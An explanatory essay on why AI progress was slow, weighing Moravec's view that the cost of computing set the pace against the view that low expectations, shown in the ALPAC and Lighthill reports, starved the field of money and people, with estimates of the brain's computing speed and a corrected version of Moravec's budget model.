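# Hardware cost or doubt about machine intelligence: two explanations of slow AI progress

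## What the two explanations claim

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford University's artificial intelligence (AI) project in 1963, defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Several other pioneers of the field expected it to advance quickly. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design its own successor would exist by 1978. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the field would solve most of the problem within a generation. None of these predictions came true in the time given.

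Two explanations for slow AI progress have persisted. One is that computing power has cost too much. The other is that no machine can have general intelligence, or that enough people believed this to keep money and talent away.

How slow AI progress has been depends on whose forecast it is measured against. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found that later writers often exaggerate the hype. Simon, for instance, also said that people would keep their greatest advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face service. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. AI is far behind Simon's schedule, but it is not behind the forecast of the 42% who expected it to take more than 50 years, which meant after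 2022.

### Slow in the past, slow in the future

People offer "hardware" or "impossibility" to explain why AI fell short between 1960 and 1990, and also to explain why general intelligence would still be decades away now. Someone can consistently choose a different explanation for each.

Past slowness is evidence about future progress only to the extent that the same obstacle remains. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, blamed AI's stalled decades on the cost of computers in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Because that cost was falling, he predicted much faster progress in the next fifty years than in the last fifty. Someone else might think that the early field mostly lacked good methods, that it has since found them, and that the supply of chips will now limit progress.

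### The basic terms

*General intelligence* is the ability to do the whole range of mental work that people do. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its chess chips could do nothing except chess. A machine with general intelligence could play chess, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar trade.

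Definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the forecasts depended heavily on wording. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

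*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Training, the stage in which a program adjusts itself to examples, uses some of it, and each run of the finished program uses more. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Many writers abbreviate FLOP per second as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with the total number of FLOP, and Sarma and colleagues give the speed in one place where they mean the total.

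*MIPS*, millions of instructions per second, is an older measure of a computer's speed. Moravec estimated that 1 MIPS is enough for a program to track a white line against a mottled background, and 100 MIPS is enough to follow a road. He put the whole human brain at 100 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, a commenter in the exchange that Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that a machine's MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the design of the chip. He accepted the measure because there was nothing better, and considered it accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten.

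*Price-performance* is how much computing speed a dollar buys. In the mid-1980s a typical workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS), so a dollar bought 100 instructions per second. By 1990 the same speed cost $1,000, and a dollar bought 1,000.

*Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. For example, searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes half a million comparisons on average if a program reads from the top, but about 20 if it repeatedly checks the middle entry and discards the half that can't contain the name. These gains multiply with gains in hardware. If a laboratory gets ten times the compute and a method that needs half as much, its *effective compute* grows twentyfold.

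### Hardware, impossibility and the missing idea

People who hold the *hardware view* think that the cost and supply of compute set the pace of AI. They think methods matter too, but that researchers find them by trial and error on the machines they can afford, so new methods appear at roughly the same time as the machines needed to develop them. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers an enormous computer overnight. He claimed that compute was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

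The *impossibility view* is that no computer, however fast, can have general intelligence. Cheaper chips and larger budgets make no difference, because the obstacle lies in what a computer is. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published one of the earliest critiques of AI in 1961, argued similarly that translating between languages needs intuition and that computers cannot have intuition.

A third position, the *missing-idea view*, is that a machine can have general intelligence, but only by a method that nobody has found yet. McCarthy held this view. In *What is artificial intelligence?* he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds a current version. He argues that large language models (programs trained to predict text) lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan.

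It can be hard to tell which of these views an author holds. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. Read literally, Dreyfus held the impossibility view, but in context he was much closer to saying that the field needed a different method. Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right about the methods of the 1960s.

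### Two meanings of "true intelligence"

People who say that machines can't be truly intelligent may mean that machines will never do what people do, such as run a laboratory or argue a difficult case in court. Or they may mean that a machine could do all of this without understanding anything.

The claim about performance is a forecast, and a machine that did the work would refute it. The claim about understanding is compatible with any timeline for what machines achieve. For example, the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind, which could be true whether such a system arrives in 2030 or 2300.

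In *The Singularity*, Chalmers sets aside the question of inner understanding when he asks what effects advanced machines would have. He starts from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which concerns only what the machine can do. Chalmers argues that such machines would change the world whether or not they were conscious.

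Critics sometimes shift from one claim to the other. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that produce fluent text by matching patterns, without understanding it. If this lack of understanding makes a system fail on unfamiliar problems, tests can detect it and forecasts should account for it. It may still matter a good deal to philosophy, but gives no reason to expect slow progress, if it never affects what the system does.

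### Belief as a reason and belief as a cause

A forecaster who thinks that machines cannot be intelligent has a reason to predict that AGI will never come, and whether that reason is good depends on the facts about machines. If a funding agency turns down a grant because it holds the same belief, the belief causes delay even if it is false.

The *low-expectations explanation* is the historical claim that disbelief in machine intelligence reduced the money and effort spent on it. The relevant evidence is budgets and what the people who controlled them thought at the time; arguments about the nature of computation cannot settle the claim. The explanation is separate from the impossibility view, because people who blame doubters for AI's lack of funding usually think the doubters were wrong.

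Sarma and colleagues call the general mechanism reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their example of an optimistic forecast is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Chip makers adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They give no comparable example of a pessimistic forecast, the kind the low-expectations explanation depends on.

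Cost and belief are also harder to separate than the two explanations suggest. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and by Moravec's estimate they were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power. AI researchers did not get to use them. When a commenter in Hanson's exchange with Moravec asked why nobody would spend the money, Moravec replied that there was not enough "perceived need or plausibility" that it would pay off. Whether a computer is too expensive depends on what the buyer expects from it, and a weapons laboratory expected more than a funder of AI did.

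Optimism could also hold down spending on hardware. According to Moravec, a minor reason AI researchers had small computers was that McCarthy and others thought the machines they already had were powerful enough. They had no doubt that machines could be intelligent.

### Whether AI is slow at all

After the advances of 2025 and 2026, many people reject the premise that AI progress is slow. Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys of 2022 and 2023. For a less demanding target, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a date of about 2070 in 2020 and have since moved it to about 2033. By the end of 2025, AI systems could also finish, about half the time, some software tasks that take a professional several hours. Some estimates have moved later, however. Late in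 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from around 2027 to around 2030. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI a decade away, which is still sooner than mainstream expert surveys of the 2010s predicted. Anyone who accepts such dates only has to explain why progress was slow in the past.

### A date that moves with prices, and no date

In practice, the two explanations allow different forecasts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recorded how his forecast had changed over thirty years. The date moved each time because he had changed his assumption about who would pay. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could build a sufficient computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in sight, and he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer with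 the kind of backing that weapons laboratories had. In the mid-1980s he stopped assuming any special funding and asked when a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough, which gave a date of 2020 or 2030.

He put the same reasoning into a toy model during the exchange with Hanson. It amounts to a single formula:

T = h × log₂(R / (p × b))

Here T is the number of years until the hardware suffices, R is the speed that general intelligence requires, p is today's price-performance, b is the yearly budget for one machine, and h is the time it takes the price of computing to halve. Moravec set R at 100 million MIPS and assumed that $100,000 a year buys 100 MIPS and that prices halve every year. The machine is then a million times too slow. Closing that gap takes about 20 halvings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the budget per machine rises to $10 million, the machine is ten thousand times too slow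 and AI arrives in year 14.

The formula's result changes surprisingly little with the estimate of the brain's speed. Sandberg's rough estimate was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, which adds less than seven years if prices halve every year. The rate at which prices fall matters much more. If they halve every two years, the 20 years become 40.

Another assumption of the model is that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Hanson objected that the model left out the number of trials researchers must make and how that number depends on the number of researchers. Moravec himself doubted that ten people with supercomputers could finish the work in time.

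People who hold the missing-idea view cannot use the formula, because price trends do not predict when an insight will come. McCarthy's estimate in 1977 was "five to 500 years". On the impossibility view, R has no value, so no change in the price of computing would give a date for AGI.

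## Moravec's case that AI stood still because computers were too expensive

In the early 1970s Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, was trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's mainframe was much too slow to do this in real time, and Moravec concluded that it was even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. McCarthy disagreed. He thought existing machines were fast enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

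Moravec argued against this view in his 1998 article, claiming that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and that for thirty years they got none. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The figure for general growth may be too low. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) found that computer performance grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, a rate that gives roughly a 500,000-fold increase over thirty years. The 1 MIPS figure comes from Moravec himself, who worked on some of the machines.

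### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After that they bought cheaper machines each decade, and the speed of their computers hardly changed.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
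| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The money available for each machine fell about as fast as computing became cheaper. In the 1960s the United States still supported AI moderately, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made it wary of another technological surprise. Funding shrank in the 1970s. The Stanford laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in that decade as a gift from the manufacturer. Budgets recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were sharing them.

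By 1990 nearly every researcher had a computer. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, describes the field as saturated, so that further hardware gains finally went into speed rather than more machines. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

At the end of the 1980s, programs on 10-MIPS machines could read most printed text by using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

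These cases fit the hardware view, but they do not isolate the effect of hardware. For example, the speech recogniser Sphinx II ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Its success does not show how well it would have worked without the extra circuitry or without the recordings.

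### Chess, the field that had large machines

Chess comes closest to a controlled comparison because computer companies, wanting publicity, lent chess programmers large machines throughout the thirty years. According to Moravec's replies to Hanson, the Control Data and Cray supercomputers that played chess were being tested before delivery to weapons laboratories.

Chess programs improved steadily while the rest of AI seemed stuck. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that their rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, the level of a world champion. He credits a handful of good ideas, which programmers found by trial and error, and stored openings and endgames. But he gives most weight to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

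Chess may not represent the rest of AI well. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commenter in the exchange with Hanson, thought it was unusually simple because a program can make a lot of progress by searching through moves. He considered Go much harder and everyday thinking harder still. He also reminded Moravec that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and he thought not much had come of it. Moravec answered that most of the field still underrated scale. He noted that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that the computers of the period had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million.

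### From the retina to the whole brain

That factor depends on an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which Moravec derived from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because he knew roughly what it does and how many instructions a robot vision program needs to do the same.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So the retina is worth

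100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and if the rest of it does as much computing per cubic centimetre, it is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This was Moravec's third estimate. In the early 1970s he had counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². In the mid-1980s, he recounts, he started from the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

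Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each. At chess, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would make the two evenly matched. The check is weak because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency and could have found a tenth or a thousandth just as plausible.

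Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample. It is flat and highly regular, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He proposed scaling by neurons, which gives a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Because this is smaller than Moravec's ratio of 100,000, it lowers the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec's figure would then be too large, not one or two orders of magnitude too small as Sandberg said.

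His other calculation does raise the figure. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec replied to him that counting signals is a poor way to measure useful computation. Moravec granted that his own estimate would be too high if the retina is denser in computation than other tissue, and too low if it is less dense.

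### Later estimates of the brain's speed

The most thorough later review is Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's work takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

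Carlsmith also objects that Moravec's account leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signalling when something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, because a network may use far more compute than the task requires.

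Some estimates are much higher because they are for a different task, simulating the brain's biology. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, quotes figures by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for doing this at three levels of detail. Other estimates differ in a single assumption. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that every neuron works at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 signals a second, while Carlsmith assumes at most one signal a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a middle value and concedes that the question has "no canonical answer".

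| Estimate | Operations per second | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | retina, scaled by volume |
| Sandberg, replying to Moravec | 10¹⁶ | signals between columns of the cortex |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, quoted by Grace | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ | simulating the biology at three levels of detail |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | signals across synapses at average rates |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | neurons at their maximum rate |
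| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | middle of published values from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |

Moravec's estimate is lower than most of the others but within Carlsmith's range. Grace estimated that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years, and at that rate the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range are only about sixteen years apart.

### Hanson's two objections

Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one any AI researcher had. If it depended on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the largest, a chart of typical machines was irrelevant, and Moravec had to show that nobody outside a few fields had more than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands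 of small processors, before 1990.

Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers used small computers mainly because they lacked money. All the millions that AI had spent over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. A lesser reason was that McCarthy and others believed larger machines were unnecessary. In 1992, Moravec had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

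The comparison with supercomputers also shows that a shortage of money can explain only part of AI's slow progress. In 1990 a supercomputer did about a billion calculations a second, a thousand times the speed available to an AI program. AI programs reached that speed in 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to a later version of Moravec's chart. So by 1990 the lack of money had put the field about ten years behind the best hardware. But by Moravec's estimate, even that hardware was a hundred thousand times slower than a brain. With more money, the field might have had working speech recognition and self-steering robots earlier, but it would not have had the hardware for general intelligence.

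Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these problems looked limited by computing speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where a program fails because it hasn't been given enough information about the world and faster computers would not necessarily help.

Moravec thought those researchers had made "a giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He said most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether those terabytes could be gathered as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

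I. J. Good's generation assumed that people would write an intelligent program by hand. If they have to, Hanson's distinction is a serious problem for Moravec, but it matters less if the program learns. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly. Moravec saw early signs of this in the 1990s, when 100-MIPS programs had so many settings that learning adjusted them better than programmers could. But a learning program also needs data, which cheaper chips do not supply.

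### Four ways to spend the same budget

Moravec built his toy model to answer the suggestion that funders should fire most researchers. It starts with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs another $100,000, for a total of $200 million. The computers reach the required speed in year 20. He then fired some of the researchers in the model and gave the rest larger computers.

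However, Moravec undercounted the savings. If 500 researchers leave, the money for their salaries becomes available as well as their computers. The remaining 500 cost $50 million in salaries, which leaves $150 million for computing, or $300,000 each. That is three times as much computing as each had before, but Moravec allowed for only twice as much. The table corrects all four cases, with his rounded dates in brackets.

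| Researchers | Computing for each, Moravec | Years needed | Computing for each, with saved salaries | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 19.9 (20) | 1× | 19.9 |
| 500 | 2× | 18.9 (19) | 3× | 18.3 |
| 125 | 8× | 16.9 (17) | 15× | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100× | 13.3 (14) | 199× | 12.3 |

The correction never gains a full year, because it never as much as doubles the computing that Moravec allowed, and in the model a doubling is worth one year.

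The difficulty is the number of researchers. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, compared with 140 for ten people working for 14 years. Moravec argued that many contributions come down to luck, so a field needs a lot of people trying things. Hanson pointed out that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the model would imply that the best plan is to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough.

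In a later reply to another commenter, David Villa, Moravec said he was not campaigning for an expensive crash programme because computing power grows only in proportion to the money spent, but exponentially with time. He preferred to keep working patiently towards AI "around 2020", even if a crash programme might bring it a few years sooner.

### Why a slow past pointed to a fast future

Many experienced AI researchers in the 1990s thought that human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had barely matched an insect. Moravec disagreed. The computing power available to AI programs had not grown during thirty of those years, so he thought that period gave no evidence about what growing power would achieve. Between 1990 and 1998 it grew five-hundredfold. At one doubling a year, 500 MIPS becomes 100 million in about eighteen years. Moravec was more cautious, and forecast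 that cheap machines would reach the required speed in the 2020s and home computers would reach it before 2030.

Moravec later added an argument about how difficult the software would be to develop. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and fish with brains like a guppy's appeared about 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years of evolution might take engineers about 35 years. Moravec said this estimate depended on evolutionary time being a rough guide to engineering difficulty, for which he had no strong evidence.

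Moravec's whole case assumes that compute was the obstacle during those thirty years. If McCarthy was right that the machines were fast enough, then capable people searched for the necessary ideas for three decades and did not find them, which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

### When 100 million MIPS became affordable

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade of 1998, and they did. According to *In Pursuit of the Sun, from Jules Janssen to the Present Day* (2024), a history of solar astronomy, the fastest machines used for scientific modelling reached 10¹² FLOP per second around 1995 and 10¹⁵ in 2008.

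Cheap machines took longer to reach Moravec's figure. Grace converted it to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and found that computing at that speed cost about $3 an hour in 2015. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts a 2022 graphics card that gave over 50 billion FLOP per second per dollar, in 2024 prices. At that rate, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second costs about $2,000, and Grace's lower figure costs about $600. American consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998 and 2024, so even $2,000 is close to $1,000 in the dollars of Moravec's 1998 article. The prices are for the chip or card alone, and the speeds are theoretical maximums that real programs seldom reach.

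The hardware forecast was right, and by 2008 Moravec had become too pessimistic about it. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he allowed another 20 or 30 years for personal computers to close the gap. He was wrong, however, to assume that a general-purpose computer would be what closed it. The commenter Dan Clemmensen told him in 1998 that specialised chips might get there first, and Moravec agreed that they sometimes helped, citing graphics hardware.

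The price record has brought the article new admirers. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* revived its thesis as the "compute theory of everything", and Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) refers to Moravec's "vindication". But the record confirms only how fast computing became cheaper, since the person who bought that graphics card in 2022 had no program that would give it general intelligence.

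There are two ways to reconcile this with the hardware view. Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴, may be too low, as most of the later estimates suggest. Or he may have estimated the wrong quantity, because his figure is the speed needed to run a mind, and Carlsmith notes that training a system means running it a great many times. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. Moravec had foreseen that factories would train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own computer, but he left this out when he forecast the date. Grace had warned in 2015 that if computers passed the brain's speed and nothing notable happened, that would rule out the idea that hardware is nearly all that matters, but this inference depends on an accurate estimate of the brain's speed.

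Robots are a better test because the speeds are lower and harder to dispute. Moravec predicted in 2008 that by 2010 robots as big as people, with the mind of a lizard and about 20,000 MIPS, would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. These robots did not arrive, although desktop computers already did more than 10,000 MIPS, which he had written would be enough for a robot to find its way reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. In 2026 Gwern asked him why language models write code while robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. Moravec had said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computing power for a whole brain. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is right, housework has been such a skill since about 2022.

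## The case that low expectations held AI research back

By 1990, weapons laboratories had computers about a thousand times as fast as those AI researchers used. According to the low-expectations explanation, AI researchers lacked such machines because the people who controlled budgets expected the research to fail and gave it little money.

A field can take longer to recover from losing people than from losing money. Students avoid a subject with a bad reputation, and ten years later the field lacks teachers and experienced researchers even if the funders have changed their minds. This can happen even if nobody believes machine intelligence is impossible, as long as many people think AI is a poor use of money and a poor choice of career.

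The usual evidence is two official reports, an American one on machine translation and a British one on AI as a whole.

### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mainly from Russian, for about a decade. They asked for advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect", counting only translation without a human editor. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed editors in 1962, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In one test, readers of unedited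 machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

Much of the committee's case was about demand. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's machine translations, with human editing, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Federal agencies spent about $13 million a year on all translation, so even a good program could not have saved them much. They had already spent about $20 million on the research.

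ALPAC did not think machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had written that the field had reached a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it well. Yngve was convinced that this would happen one day, but said nobody knew how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge. He thought that if automatic translation was possible at all, rapid advances in computers would make it economical.

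Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". In a news article for *Science*, Nelson (1967) could name only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

This is the best single case for the low-expectations explanation, but the timing weakens it. Hutchins notes that the projects at Michigan and Washington had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and Texas's until 1975. He thinks the committee was right about the poor quality of the translations but wrong to consider only the needs of American scientists and agencies.

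The committee also recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. When the academy's reviewers feared that readers would take the report as a reason to stop that work too, Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres. This was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. The field's reputation suffered more than the committee's advice required, as the low-expectations explanation would predict.

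### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, to buy them a PDP-10, the computer that most American AI groups used. The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs and gave him quite a strong indication of what it expected him to find. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists.

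Lighthill had never worked in AI and spent two months on the survey. He approved of automation for practical purposes and of computer models of the nervous system. He thought the work between these two, which he called "building robots" and which included programs for general problem solving, had failed. Programs succeeded only when programmers had supplied them with human knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. He reported that people who had studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems in the twentieth century, a forecast that proved correct. He declined to speculate about what would come after that.

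An overview published with the online text of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the funding body, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. Muehlhauser quotes a history that says the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) makes the weaker claim that people have held Lighthill's criticisms to be a major cause of the slowdown. Lighthill himself had expected general AI research to lose prestige as it continued to fail, and to lose funding as a result.

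The comments on Lighthill's survey show how a shortage of money and a shortage of people reinforce each other. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended basic AI research, but he thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few first-class people to use it. He wrote that good young researchers should train in America, but that the lack of a suitable machine for continuing their work would discourage them from returning. Both he and Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, asked for the PDP-10 mainly because American AI software ran on it, so part of what they wanted to pay for was compatibility with other researchers.

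But Britain was too small a part of the field for the cuts to explain slow progress worldwide. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one. If he was right, closing every British laboratory would have removed less than 5% of the two countries' combined work.

### How deep the AI winters were

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser compared date the first to about 1973, when the US military's research agency, DARPA, also reduced its support. The Mansfield Amendment, an act of Congress, had required the agency to fund research with a military purpose rather than basic research. That requirement did not depend on any opinion about whether machines could think.

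Moravec remembered budgets shrinking at Stanford, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that the promise of applications kept overall funding up during the 1970s, and he called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Both could be right if money moved from general research to *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow task. By 1986 one of these was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year, and Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. A second winter followed at the end of the 1980s, when many AI companies failed to deliver what they had promised.

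Investors in the 1980s had high expectations and plenty of money, but general intelligence came no closer. The boom is therefore evidence against the idea that low expectations alone held AI research back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the investors mostly paid for expert systems, which they could fund without expecting them to become generally intelligent.

### The combinatorial explosion as a claim about cost

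Lighthill's main technical argument was about the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. If a program has n choices at each step and looks r steps ahead, the number of sequences is

n × n × ... × n (r times) = nʳ.

With ten choices at each step, looking ten steps ahead means examining 10¹⁰ sequences. A computer a million times as fast can examine 10¹⁶ sequences in the same time, which lets it look only sixteen steps ahead. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

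Lighthill's argument is partly about the price of computing, since a search that needs 10²¹ operations is possible in principle but costs too much. He also gave the limits of computers as one reason why robots worked in tiny worlds, such as a table top with coloured blocks. A large computer was "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about those blocks with Terry Winograd's language program. Lighthill's report, which is famous for lowering expectations of AI, therefore relied in part on the hardware view.

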